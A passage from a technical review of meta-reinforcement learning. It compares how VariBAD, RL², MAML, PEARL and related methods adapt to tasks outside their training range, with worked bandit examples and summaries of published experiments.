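They illustrated it on a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, where the agent starts each 15-step episode in the same corner. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically and, from the second episode on, does as well as an agent that knows the goal. Posterior sampling, the counterpart of Thompson sampling, is simpler. It picks one possible goal at random, walks straight to it, and picks another if it was wrong. This method revisits many squares, and it needed six episodes to match an agent that knows the goal. VariBAD matched that agent from the third episode on. The decoder's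 predictions also showed what the agent believed, since the predicted chance of reward fell to zero on each empty square it had visited.

On the half-cheetah and ant tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. Both nearly matched a policy that was given the task as an input, although RL² lagged behind on the half-cheetah's direction task. Methods that adapt with gradient steps needed far more experience in each new task. In the direction tasks, the agent again had to infer only one bit, which rewards during the episode can reveal within a few steps.

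### Two machines in training, a third at test

The two-machine example also shows what happens when such an agent faces a task that its prior excludes. The example is simple enough to work out by hand for the ideal agent, which is exactly Bayes-optimal for the training distribution.

Before the first pull, the two machines are equally likely. A win on arm 1 is nine times as likely on the first machine as on the second (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first machine by 9. A loss on arm 1 multiplies them by 1/9. On arm 2 it is the reverse, with a loss favouring the first machine. Let $k$ be the number of results that favoured the first machine minus the number that favoured the second. The odds are then $9^k$ to 1:

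| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first machine | 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

Both arms give equally strong evidence, so the agent has no reason to explore. It pulls arm 1 when $k$ is positive and arm 2 when $k$ is negative, and we let it break ties towards arm 1. On the training machines, it makes only 0.78 wrong pulls per game on average, however long the game is, and 0.5 of those come from the first pull, which is a guess.

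Now the agent faces a machine whose arms have win rates of 0.6 and 0.8, so arm 2 is better. When $k$ is 0 or more, the agent pulls arm 1, and $k$ rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. When $k$ is below 0, it pulls arm 2, where a win lowers $k$ with probability 0.8 and a loss raises it with probability 0.2. So $k$ follows a random walk that tends to move away from zero on both sides.

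Let $d$ be the probability that a walk at 0 ever gets down to −1. It either falls at once, or rises to 1 and then has to come down two levels, each with probability $d$:

$$d=0.4+0.6\,d^2$$

The solutions are $2/3$ and $1$. The walk drifts upwards here, so the right one is $2/3$. Similarly, the probability $u$ of ever climbing back from −1 to 0 satisfies $u=0.2+0.8\,u^2$, which gives $u=1/4$.

Let $x$ be the probability that the agent, starting at 0, ends up on arm 1 for good. With probability $1/3$ it never leaves arm 1. With probability $2/3$ it moves to arm 2 at some point, and then it returns to 0 with probability $1/4$ and faces the same situation again:

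$$x=\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14\,x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=0.4$$

The agent settles on the worse arm in four games out of ten. Its long-run average is 0.72 wins per pull, hardly more than the 0.70 it would get by pulling arms at random. Breaking ties towards arm 2 lowers the probability of ending on the worse arm to 0.1.

More pulls don't help. On arm 1, $k$ grows by 0.2 per pull on average, so after a hundred pulls it is around 20 and the odds in favor of the first machine are about $10^{19}$ to 1, even though the agent is facing neither the first machine nor the second. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the prior with each other. An arm that wins 60 percent of the time fits a win rate of 0.9 better than one of 0.1, so whichever arm the agent pulls looks more and more like the good one.

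Comparing the agent's predictions with its results would reveal the mistake. An agent that is sure it is playing the first machine expects about 90 wins in 100 pulls of arm 1, give or take 3, but gets about 60. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest using VariBAD's decoder in this way, treating poor predictions as a sign that the task is out-of-distribution and that further training may be necessary. They expect that on such tasks the belief update will be incorrect and the policy will not have learned how to act on beliefs it never received in training.

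Wang and colleagues trained networks on these two machines, among other distributions, and their results fit the example. The networks trained on the two machines did worse on machines with two independent win rates, which could be 0.6 and 0.8, than networks trained on independent arms. But they did well on new machines whose two win rates add up to 1, including the hard pair of 0.6 and 0.4. On any such machine, a win on one arm is exactly as likely as a loss on the other, so the random walk of $k$ drifts towards the better arm whichever arm the agent pulls. The ideal policy for 0.9 and 0.1 is also ideal for all these other machines. Whether a test task lies outside the training distribution therefore matters less than whether it breaks the regularity that the policy depends on.

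A real network may also behave differently from the ideal agent. Sixty wins in a hundred pulls of one arm almost never happens on either training machine, so training does not determine what the network does after such a history. Ortega and colleagues note that its behaviour then depends on how well it generalizes. Short mixed runs of wins and losses do occur in training, so training does shape what the network does in the first few pulls, where much of the damage happens.

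### The same machine with gradient steps

An agent that changes its weights can be simpler still. Let it have a single weight $\theta$ and pull arm 1 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. On the machine with win rates 0.6 and 0.8, its expected reward per pull is $0.6p+0.8(1-p)=0.8-0.2p$, and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

$$-0.2\,p(1-p)$$

This is negative for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so an exact gradient step makes the worse arm less likely. The formula contains no prior over machines, so it cannot exclude the true one.

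The factor $p(1-p)$ brings the gradient close to zero if earlier training has left the agent almost certain to pull arm 1. With a step size of 1, it takes about 67 exact updates to get from $p=0.9$ down to 0.5, about 540 from 0.99, and about 5,070 from 0.999. Gradient updates are also slow on a familiar machine. With win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that starts at $p=0.5$ needs about 134 updates to reach 0.99, while the ideal inferring agent is 90 percent sure after one pull.

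A larger step size would shorten all of these, but a real agent has to estimate the gradient from its own pulls, and larger steps amplify the noise in that estimate. At $p=0.99$, a batch of twenty pulls has an 82 percent chance of never including arm 2. A step along the exact gradient is guaranteed to move in the right direction, but a step along an estimated gradient does so only on average.

The inferring agent is fast because it considers only two machines. One result is enough for 90 percent confidence because the agent rules out every other pair of win rates in advance, including 0.6 and 0.8. Beck and colleagues describe the same trade-off across the field, with policy gradients at the general end and recurrent networks at the specialized end, but they do not think it is necessarily inherent to the problem.

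### What a broader prior buys

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of machine. Suppose the two win rates are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The training distribution then covers the machine with win rates of 0.6 and 0.8. As the agent pulls arm 1, its estimate of that arm's win rate approaches the true 0.6. An untried arm 2 still has a 40 percent chance of being better, which is a good reason to try it in a long game.

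But the agent now learns less from each result. After one win on arm 1, the probability that arm 1 is the better arm is only 2/3. After $n$ wins in a row it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so it takes eight straight wins to reach the 90 percent that the narrow prior gave after one. Wang and colleagues found this disadvantage in practice. On every distribution in which the two win rates were linked, networks trained on independent arms had higher regret, meaning that they lost more reward by pulling the worse arm.

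A Bayesian predictor that gives the true task $M$ prior probability $P(M)$ assigns any sequence of results at least $P(M)$ times the probability that $M$ assigns it. Its total excess loss over a predictor that knows $M$ is therefore at most $-\log_2P(M)$ bits, however long the sequence. That is 1 bit for a task with prior probability 1/2 and about 10 bits for one with 1/1000. For a task with prior probability zero, there is no limit. The bound applies to prediction, not reward, but it suggests that giving other tasks even a little prior probability helps a lot.

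Such a mixture works well in the example. Suppose 98 percent of training games use the two original machines and 2 percent use machines whose arms have independent, uniformly distributed win rates. After one win on arm 1, the probability of the first machine is still 88 percent, compared with 90 percent without the mixture. If arm 1 wins 12 of 20 pulls, the odds are more than five to one that the machine is neither of the original two.

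That calculation assumes an exact Bayesian agent. A network trained on this mixture would see the unusual machines in one game out of fifty and would have to learn how to play them from those games. The mixture also protects only against possibilities the designer thought to include. For example, an agent that assumes fixed win rates has no hypothesis for a machine whose win rates change during play. Wang and colleagues trained agents on such machines, and the agents learned to give recent results more weight when the rates changed quickly, but only because the training games included both slow and fast changes.

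## Testing both routes outside the training range

The two agents that faced the unfamiliar slot machine were idealized. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested real agents in the same situation in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained MAML, RL² and VariBAD on one group of tasks, moved them to tasks outside that group, and measured their final performance.

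### The argument for consistency

In terms of returns, an adaptation method is consistent if, as its data grow without limit,

$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}|\to\infty}J_{\mathcal{M}}\bigl(f_\theta(\mathcal{D})\bigr)=\max_{\pi}J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\quad\text{for every task }\mathcal{M}$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the expected return in task $\mathcal{M}$ and $f_\theta$ is the inner loop.

The argument for MAML's consistency is that its inner loop is an ordinary policy gradient, which can learn a task from random weights. It should therefore also be able to learn one from meta-trained weights, whatever the training tasks were. There is no such argument for RL² and VariBAD, which keep their weights fixed and may misidentify an unfamiliar task however much data they receive, as the ideal player trained on two machines did.

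MAML's outer loop can choose only the starting weights, but Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that this need not reduce its flexibility in supervised learning. In a deep enough network, one gradient step can approximate any way of turning a set of labelled examples into a prediction, as long as the order of the examples doesn't matter. The proof requires that the correct answer can be recovered from the gradient of the loss. Squared error meets this requirement, but absolute error doesn't, because its gradient gives only the direction of a mistake and not its size.

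Finn and Levine trained MAML and two methods that take the examples as input on sine waves with heights from 0.1 to 5. All three did about equally well on waves in that range. On waves with heights from 5 to 10 and phases not used in training, MAML did better than the other two. But every example here came with the correct answer, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to find out for itself which actions are good.

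For such an agent, the argument makes three assumptions that may fail. It assumes unlimited data, which no agent has. It assumes the agent will find the new reward, but the agent collects data with a policy shaped by its old tasks, which may never go where that reward is. It also assumes that gradient steps reach the best policy from any starting weights, while *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* claims only a locally optimal one. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically aren't consistent in theory. They use the label because gradient descent tends to work in practice, and they test whether it does so here.

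### Scoring an agent against its own expert

For every test task, Xiong and colleagues also trained an "expert", a network of the same design that started from random weights and practised only that task. They gave it the same number of time steps as the meta-trained agent had for adapting by gradient steps. The *consistency score* compares the two:

$$c_{\text{score}}=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

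$R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the meta-trained agent's return after adaptation, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the trained expert's return, and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of the network with its initial random weights. A score of 1 means the agent matches the expert, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the untrained network.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a circle with a radius of 1 and needs 20 steps to walk to a goal on the edge. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the reward is minus the distance to the goal. An untrained agent that hovers around the middle gets about −100. An expert that walks straight to the goal gets about −10, because its distance averages 0.5 on the way and is zero afterwards. If the adapted agent gets −28, its score is

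$$\frac{-28-(-100)}{-10-(-100)}=\frac{72}{90}=0.80$$

Scores can also be negative. An agent that walks to the opposite side of the circle and stays there gets about −190, for a score of −1.

The *consistency rate* measures speed as the number of steps the expert takes to reach its peak performance, divided by the number the meta-trained agent takes to reach its own. If the expert needs a million steps and the meta-trained agent needs half a million, the rate is 2. The rate is misleading on its own, because an agent that settles immediately on a bad policy also gets a high rate.

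Each score is relative to the method's own expert. MAML, RL² and VariBAD use different networks and training algorithms, so equal scores may correspond to very different returns. A score of 1 means only that the agent matched an expert that had no meta-training, so it doesn't show that meta-training helped.

### From one side of the circle to the other

In the simplest tasks, which were like the example above, Xiong and colleagues divided the circle into four quarters, trained agents on goals in one quarter and tested them on goals in another. They did this with a dense reward, equal to the negative of the distance to the goal, and again with a sparse reward, which was zero unless the agent was close to the goal.

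For the half-cheetah, they divided target speeds from −3 to 3 into six intervals, where negative speeds mean running backwards. They again trained on one interval and tested on another. In a harder test, a cheetah trained to run at particular speeds had to run as far as possible in one direction. In the hardest test, the agent trained on the cheetah and was tested on the ant, or the reverse. The ant has more sensors and joints, so they padded the cheetah's observations with zeros and ignored actions for joints the cheetah lacks.

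The table gives average scores over all pairs in which the test tasks lay outside the training range. "Fixed" means RL² and VariBAD adapted through their memory alone, and "updated" means gradient steps also changed their weights on the test task.

| Method | Circle, dense | Circle, sparse | Cheetah speeds | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
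| RL², fixed | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RL², updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With their weights fixed, the two agents that infer the task in context mostly did no better than untrained networks, and on the circle with dense reward they did worse. In the worked example, an agent that always walked to the middle of its training quarter would score about −0.4 when the goal is in a neighbouring quarter and −1 when it is opposite, for an average of −0.6. RL² scored −0.49, so it seems to have kept heading for familiar places even as its reward fell. On the cheetah, both agents partly handled small changes in speed but not large ones.

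MAML did well wherever the reward was dense, but only with a lot of experience. It had 2 million time steps for the dense circle and for the cheetah speeds, 500 times the 4,000 steps that the original runners used for their first gradient step. On the circle, that is 20,000 episodes, while the agents with fixed weights used only a few because their memory could not improve their performance further after that. The table therefore shows each method's final performance, not that MAML adapts quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

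Whether meta-training saved time depended on how far the new task was from the training tasks. On the cheetah speeds, agents with gradient updates tended to reach peak performance sooner than their experts if the new speed was closer to the training speeds than to zero. Training on speeds from 1 to 2 should therefore help with speeds from 2 to 3, while training on fast backward running should slow learning to run slowly forwards. On the dense circle, RL² and VariBAD with gradient updates learned more slowly than their experts on most unfamiliar goals, while MAML was faster on some and slower on others.

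The distance between training and test tasks was sometimes hard to judge intuitively. A cheetah trained to run at set speeds in one direction learned quite easily to run as far as possible the other way, perhaps because it already knew how to run. Moving from ant to cheetah worked much better than moving from cheetah to ant, probably because the ant has extra sensors and joints that an agent trained on the cheetah has never used.

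### A gradient of exactly zero

MAML scored 0.00 on the circle with sparse reward. Xiong and colleagues found that its gradients stayed at zero for every weight throughout adaptation. An agent trained on goals to the left walked left, earned nothing, and so received no information about where else to go. It had 5 million steps, or 50,000 episodes, to adapt, but its behavior would not have changed over them. Its consistency rate was still very high because it reached its peak performance immediately.

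This is the same problem as in the toy example with a goal on a line, but in a trained network. Finn and Levine's proof assumes that the correct answer can be recovered from the gradient, but the gradient is zero for every goal on the far side of the circle, so it can't distinguish between them. Even unlimited data doesn't help if the policy keeps collecting the same kind. Meta-training did harm here because it had narrowed the region the agent explored.

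The failure on the sparse circle was one of exploration, but RL² with updated weights also had trouble on the dense circle, where the reward gave guidance from every position. It scored only 0.52 there. Its expert had the same network and the same 2 million steps, and differed mainly in its starting weights. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the return may hardly change with small changes to the meta-trained weights, or that a good solution may lie further from them. The gradient-following slot-machine player had a simple form of this problem when it started almost certain of the wrong arm.

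### Updating the weights of agents that infer

Gradient updates raised the scores of both inferring agents on every group of tasks. VariBAD's score rose from −0.20 to 0.91 on the dense circle, slightly above MAML's, and from −0.05 to 0.99 on the cheetah speeds, level with MAML's. An agent built for inference can therefore also learn by gradient steps, even if it wasn't meta-trained for them as MAML is.

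Updated VariBAD made some progress even on the sparse circle, scoring 0.29, and RL² scored 0.42. Xiong and colleagues plotted VariBAD's paths and found that the version with fixed weights always took the same route to the left. The updated version moved in all directions and sometimes found the goal. It also received zero reward at first, but other parts of the agent could still learn. The encoder adjusted to the new movements, which changed the input to the policy. The part that predicts future reward was also being trained, which probably pushed the policy to try new behaviour. This exploration is accidental, so the agent may never find the goal.

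In these tests the updated agent practised a single task, so it no longer had to work out which task it was in. This makes the hybrid close to ordinary fine-tuning of a recurrent network. In a more ambitious test, Xiong and colleagues continued meta-training on many tasks from the new range and then tested the agent on others from that range. They give the example of a self-driving car that can adapt to cities in one country and has to learn to adapt to cities in another.

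Here the experts were agents meta-trained from scratch in the new range. VariBAD scored 0.99 on the dense circle, 0.79 on the sparse one and 1.05 on the cheetah speeds. RL² scored 0.84, 0.71 and 0.98, and MAML scored 0.70, −0.02 and 0.80. VariBAD and RL², which infer the task in context, had recovered most of their ability to adapt through memory, but to different tasks than before. This took as much training as the original meta-training, and on the dense circle no method learned faster than its expert.

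An agent that can both infer the task in context and update its weights needs a way to choose between the two. Constantly updating the weights made VariBAD temporarily worse on familiar tasks, especially on the sparse circle. VariBAD's prediction errors might signal when to start updating, but Xiong and colleagues left the detection of unfamiliar tasks to later work.

These results are from 2021 and come from small networks in simulation, averaged over three training runs. They are good evidence that recurrent agents with fixed weights fail outside the narrow ranges they were trained on, but little evidence about networks trained on thousands of varied tasks.

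### Frozen weights just outside the range

A year later, an experiment with the half-cheetah seemed to show the opposite. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) introduced TrMRL, which replaces the recurrent network of RL² with a transformer. It keeps a queue of recent states, actions and rewards, and uses attention to combine them into a summary of the task for the policy. Melo trained it on target speeds from 0 to 3 and tested it with frozen weights on speeds from 3 to 4. Over a few episodes, it beat MAML, RL², VariBAD and PEARL, another agent that infers the task.

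Hoppmann and Scholz estimate from Melo's plot that, on speeds outside the training range, TrMRL had a return of about −100, RL² about −150, VariBAD between −100 and −300, and MAML between −400 and −500. MAML was already behind on speeds within the range, with a return of about −150 compared with about −25 for the memory agents. Melo concludes that TrMRL learned a robust way of adapting, while the others memorized aspects of the training tasks.

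The scores are also consistent with TrMRL merely recognizing the nearest familiar task and MAML barely moving from its starting policy. If episodes last 200 steps and the reward is minus the error in speed, as in the original MAML tests, an agent that always ran at 3, the highest speed it knew, would be off by 0.5 on average and score about −100. An agent that stayed at 1.5, the middle of the training range, would score about −400.

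This is consistent with the 2021 result because the tests differed. Xiong and colleagues gave MAML thousands of episodes and included large changes, such as running backwards. Melo gave it a few episodes and moved the targets just outside the training range. With so few episodes and such a small change, a good guess from memory helps more than correct but slow gradient updates. Larger changes remained difficult. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that its method, which also compares experience across episodes, outperformed TrMRL on robot-arm tasks that differed from those in training, but it still describes generalization to distinct tasks as a challenge.

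Better-chosen training tasks can also widen the range. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) trained a model of how an ant moves. They repeatedly searched for the target velocity at which planning with this model lost the most reward, then trained on that target. With training velocities between −3 and 3 in each direction, their agent did better on targets out to ±5 than versions trained on randomly drawn targets. But the agent was given the reward formula, including the target velocity, so it had to work out how to run at an unfamiliar velocity but didn't have to infer the target.

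### A general learner inside the agent

Later hybrids do change the picture in one respect, because they weaken the link between fixed weights and failure on unfamiliar tasks. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, left the network's weights fixed at test time but ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm alongside it. This algorithm starts afresh on each task. It counts where each action has led and what reward followed, and from these counts computes a value for every action in every state:

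$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. A transformer receives these values, the number of times the agent has tried each action, and the history that RL² would receive. When the agent first reaches a goal in a maze, the calculation passes the goal's value back along all the routes the agent has explored. If two routes cross, the calculation can combine parts of both into a shorter one. The transformer doesn't have to work this out from a long list of past steps.

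As the agent gathers experience, the values approach the correct ones in any task, familiar or not, if it tries every action often enough. This restores part of the argument for consistency without changing any weights, but not all of it, because the trained transformer still determines how closely the agent follows the values and where it explores.

Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a version of RL² that also used a transformer. On slot machines with an unfamiliar spread of win rates, RL³ did slightly better, with 434.9 wins in 500 pulls against 430.2 for RL². On random problems with ten states, the two performed similarly for up to about 500 steps. After that, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. RL³ was also clearly better in mazes with more obstacles, more dangerous tiles or goals only in the corners.

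RL³'s advantage depended on how predictable the task was. In mazes where actions always worked as intended, both agents improved on their usual scores, and RL³'s gain was 80 percent larger. In mazes with more slippery tiles, both agents' scores fell by about the same amount. The calculation doubled the computing time in the largest mazes, although grouping the tiles in pairs cut the extra time to a tenth and kept most of the benefit. RL³ needs a list of separate states, so it can't run on the cheetah or the ant without approximation.

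*METTA* (2026) makes the memory itself the general learner, updating it by gradient steps during an episode. Its gains were especially large on families of robot-arm tasks left out of training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead identifies the task by calculation, not through the policy's trained weights. It starts with agents that have learned behaviours for many possible reward functions, each labelled by a vector, and calculates the vector that fits the rewards seen so far. One of its tests resembles the 2021 circle test, with training goals in three quadrants and test goals in the fourth. On three objectives new to the agents, ordinary meta-trained agents did not follow the new reward. Agents that calculated the vector kept improving well beyond the length of their training trials.

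## Fine-tuning against meta-learning on games and robot tasks

RL² and VariBAD did much better on unfamiliar tasks once gradient steps also updated their weights, so an engineer might ask whether meta-training is worth the added complexity. A simpler approach is to train one policy on many tasks without meta-learning, then continue training it on the new task. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared this approach with three meta-learning methods on video games and simulated robot tasks.

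### Variations and new tasks

In image classification, pretraining and fine-tuning had already matched more complex meta-learning methods. In reinforcement learning, meta-learning still seemed to be ahead, and Mandi and colleagues suspected that the tests were the reason. A few-shot image classifier has to recognise classes it never saw in training, whereas a meta-trained half-cheetah only has to run in another direction or cope with different friction. The researchers call these changes variations of one task, and argue that adapting to them is inherently easier than learning a task with new objects and goals.

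For their own tests, they assumed that no two tasks share a combination of state and action. The agent can then identify its task from one look at the screen, as with the Atari games Pong and Breakout, so a multi-task policy needs no task label. The half-cheetah, by contrast, must move to find out which direction earns the reward. The new tests were therefore harder in one way, but they removed the uncertainty that methods like RL² are designed to resolve.

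| Setting | Training | Test | Practice on each test task | Meta-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | 2 million steps | Reptile, RL² |
| RLBench | 10 robot tasks | 1 new task, in five different splits | with 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | Reptile, PEARL |
| Atari | up to 10 games | 5 new games | 100,000 steps | Reptile, PEARL |

No setting includes all three meta-learners. RL² needs fresh data from the current policy, while PEARL reuses stored data, so each works with only some of the underlying training algorithms.

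### New levels of one game

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, a character has to avoid obstacles and reach a golden coin. All agents trained for 100 million steps. The multi-task agent trained on a random mix of levels, Reptile trained on one level at a time, and RL² played each level for several episodes in a row.

On each test level, the multi-task and Reptile agents then continued training with ordinary policy gradients, while RL² played with fixed weights. Fine-tuning the multi-task agent gave the best final performance and needed the least practice, whatever the number of training levels. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve. Training on more levels helped the multi-task agent both before and after fine-tuning.

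The average rewards on the training levels help to interpret this:

| Method | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 9.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Reptile | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| RL² | 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

With 10,000 levels, RL² had learned the game as well as the multi-task agent, so poor training can't explain why it failed to improve. Reptile may have done worse on the larger sets partly because it had learned less. But with 100 levels, Reptile and the multi-task agent had almost the same training score, and the multi-task agent still adapted better.

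Mandi and colleagues rank CoinRun as the easiest of their three benchmarks, and by their own standard it hardly tests new tasks, because the colours and layouts change but the character and the goal don't. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same distinction and calls the levels of one game "variants". RL² also had little to infer, because every level calls for the same behaviour. Its memory could have helped mainly by storing parts of a level that were off the screen.

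### How PEARL infers a task

PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, is still a frequent point of comparison for new methods, according to Hoppmann and Scholz. Like VariBAD, it has an encoder that turns experience into a belief about a few numbers $z$ describing the task. The encoder reads each past step $c_n$ (state, action, reward and next state) separately, produces a bell curve for it, and multiplies the curves:

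$$q(z\mid c_1,\dots,c_N)\propto\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}\bigl(z;\,\mu(c_n),\,\sigma^2(c_n)\bigr)$$

The order of the steps doesn't affect the product, and narrower curves influence it more. If each of 100 steps yields a curve with a standard deviation of 2, the product has a standard deviation of 0.2, because the values of $1/\sigma^2$ add.

At test time, PEARL explores by posterior sampling, drawing a new $z$ for each episode. In the original experiments, it did well after two episodes on a new task and needed 20 to 100 times fewer training steps than MAML, ProMP and RL². The test tasks were all variations on the training tasks, such as new target speeds, new goal positions or a walker with altered physical parameters.

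### Ten robot tasks and an eleventh

RLBench simulates a robot arm with camera input and gives a reward only when the arm completes the task. Mandi and colleagues chose eleven tasks and trained agents on ten of them, with five demonstrations of each. They did this five times, holding out a different task each time: taking the lid off a saucepan, pushing a button, lifting a block, picking up a cup, or turning on a lamp.

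Without demonstrations of the held-out task, the fine-tuned multi-task agent did about as well as Reptile, and both did far better than PEARL and an agent trained from scratch. One or two demonstrations helped the agent trained from scratch, but made less difference to the fine-tuned agents. This is useful for robotics, where sparse rewards usually make demonstrations necessary.

Some of the held-out tasks were less new to the agent than others. Before practicing them, the multi-task agent pushed the button in 63 percent of attempts, close to its 61 percent average on its ten training tasks. It picked up the cup in 36 percent of attempts and turned on the lamp in 3 percent, and it never succeeded at the saucepan or block task.

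The first stage of the robot's policy chooses a region from a coarse three-dimensional grid of the scene, and the second zooms in on that region to decide where to put the gripper. Fine-tuning only the second stage worked almost as well as fine-tuning both. Mandi and colleagues infer that pretraining had taught the agent which object to approach, and that it mostly still had to learn how to handle the object. Fine-tuning on the new task alone worked better than mixing in the ten old ones, perhaps because the network could then forget skills it no longer needed.

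### When the picture gives the task away

PEARL started the held-out robot tasks at about the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different from each other that the agent never had to work out from experience which one it was in, and so never learned to form a useful belief about the task.

PEARL's training objective shows how this could happen. Rakelly and colleagues train the encoder together with a critic, a network that predicts the return of each action. In simplified form, the encoder minimizes

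$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a,z)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the return the critic should predict, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. This term is zero if the belief is the standard bell curve for every encoder input, and it grows as the belief becomes more specific. For one number $z$, the penalty for a belief centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 is about $1.6\beta$. Training therefore favours a specific belief only if it improves the critic's predictions.

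Now suppose that the image always reveals the task, so that the task is a function $g(s)$ of the state. The correct value of each action in task $\mathcal{M}$ is then

$$Q^*_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)=Q^*_{g(s)}(s,a)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the state and the action, so a good enough critic can match it exactly without $z$. An encoder that ignores all experience therefore has the lowest possible loss. The agent can still collect experience on an unfamiliar task, but it has not been trained to use that experience.

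The same would happen to the robot searching for a hidden spot if the spot were red in every training task. The robot would learn to walk towards red and would not need to remember where it had already looked, so it would not know how to search for an invisible spot. Training teaches an agent to infer the task only if some situations look the same but require different actions, and experience helps the agent tell them apart.

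This explains the result well, but the evidence is indirect. A more direct check would be to give the policy a belief formed on a different task and see whether its actions change. Mandi and colleagues also ran an easier test in which only the colour of the button changed, with ten colours in training and five new ones at test time. PEARL adapted without gradient updates. But every method could already push the new buttons without practice, and the colour is visible in the image, so this doesn't show that PEARL adapts when it has to infer something hidden.

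Another possible explanation is that there were too few training tasks. An encoder trained on only ten tasks would have little basis for describing an eleventh, even if it had learned to tell the ten apart perfectly. The RLBench experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the agent had no need to infer the task during training.

Results on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks, suggest that the number of tasks also matters. The benchmark hides the exact goal position within each task, so agents have to learn from rewards during training. In its ML45 version, agents train on 45 tasks and are tested on five new ones. Grigsby and colleagues consider 45 tasks too few for an agent to learn how to adapt to a new one. *Meta-World+* (2025) likewise finds that meta-learning methods struggle more with a small number of distinct tasks than with hidden goals in a single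 task, and calls for benchmarks with a wider range of tasks. Having to infer a goal position during training evidently doesn't prepare an agent to infer an entirely new task. Other researchers have since trained agents on far more tasks.

### Atari, where little transferred

In the Atari experiment, the controls, objects and goals differed between games. Agents trained on five or ten games and then had 100,000 steps to adapt to each of Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider, with ten runs per game. Agents trained from scratch were competitive with every pretrained agent. Reptile with ten training games clearly outperformed them on Assault but did worse on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider.

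PEARL again failed to improve through its context. When Mandi and colleagues also updated its weights on three of the games, it did about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile agents. So its pretrained weights were about as good a starting point as theirs, but it adapted poorly without gradient steps.

Atari provides little evidence about which kind of pretraining is best, because none helped much. The agents had a million pretraining steps, or 100,000 per game if spread evenly over the ten games, which is no more than an agent trained from scratch got on its test game. The pretrained agents also had to choose among 18 actions, some of which did nothing in games with fewer controls, while the agents trained from scratch had only the actions their game used. Keeping all the pretrained weights was hardly better than keeping just the image-processing layers, which suggests that the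 games had little in common.

### What fast inference would have had to show

Long practice favours methods that change their weights. In CoinRun, the agent played 256 copies of a level at once, for 256 steps each, before every round of updates. Its weights first changed after 65,536 steps, and the full 2 million steps allowed about 30 rounds. RL² is mainly meant to improve within the first few episodes, and a small early gain would hardly show on a curve that runs for 2 million steps. A fairer test of its speed would compare the first, second and third episodes on a level, before the fine-tuned agent's first update.

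Beck and colleagues separate "few-shot" adaptation, over a handful of episodes, from "many-shot" adaptation, over hundreds or more, and note that tasks outside the training distribution may need thousands. By these definitions, Mandi and colleagues tested few-shot methods over many-shot budgets. That is reasonable if the aim is the best final policy and practice is easy to provide, but it is less informative about a robot that has to work in a new kitchen the same day. Even in simulation, fine-tuning on one RLBench task took nine hours per run on four graphics processors.

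The RL² agent's memory was also small by later standards: a recurrent network with two layers of 256 units. Grigsby and colleagues trained a transformer with 24 million parameters and a window of 768 frames on all 16 Procgen games. It scored higher on its second attempt at unseen levels than on its first, especially in games that hide part of the level. So the flat curve of 2022 did not reflect a general limit of adapting in context. However, their experiment changed the training method and the range of games as well as the memory, and it mainly compared training objectives with each other, not with fine-tuning. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, a second attempt helped on only a small set of tasks.

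This account of multi-task training also fits the robot results. Adding a game that looks completely different from the others barely makes it harder to infer the task, but it gives the agent another reward to optimize, often on a different scale. Training on a few distinct tasks is therefore harder, but it doesn't give the agent much more practice at inferring the task.

### What became of the baseline

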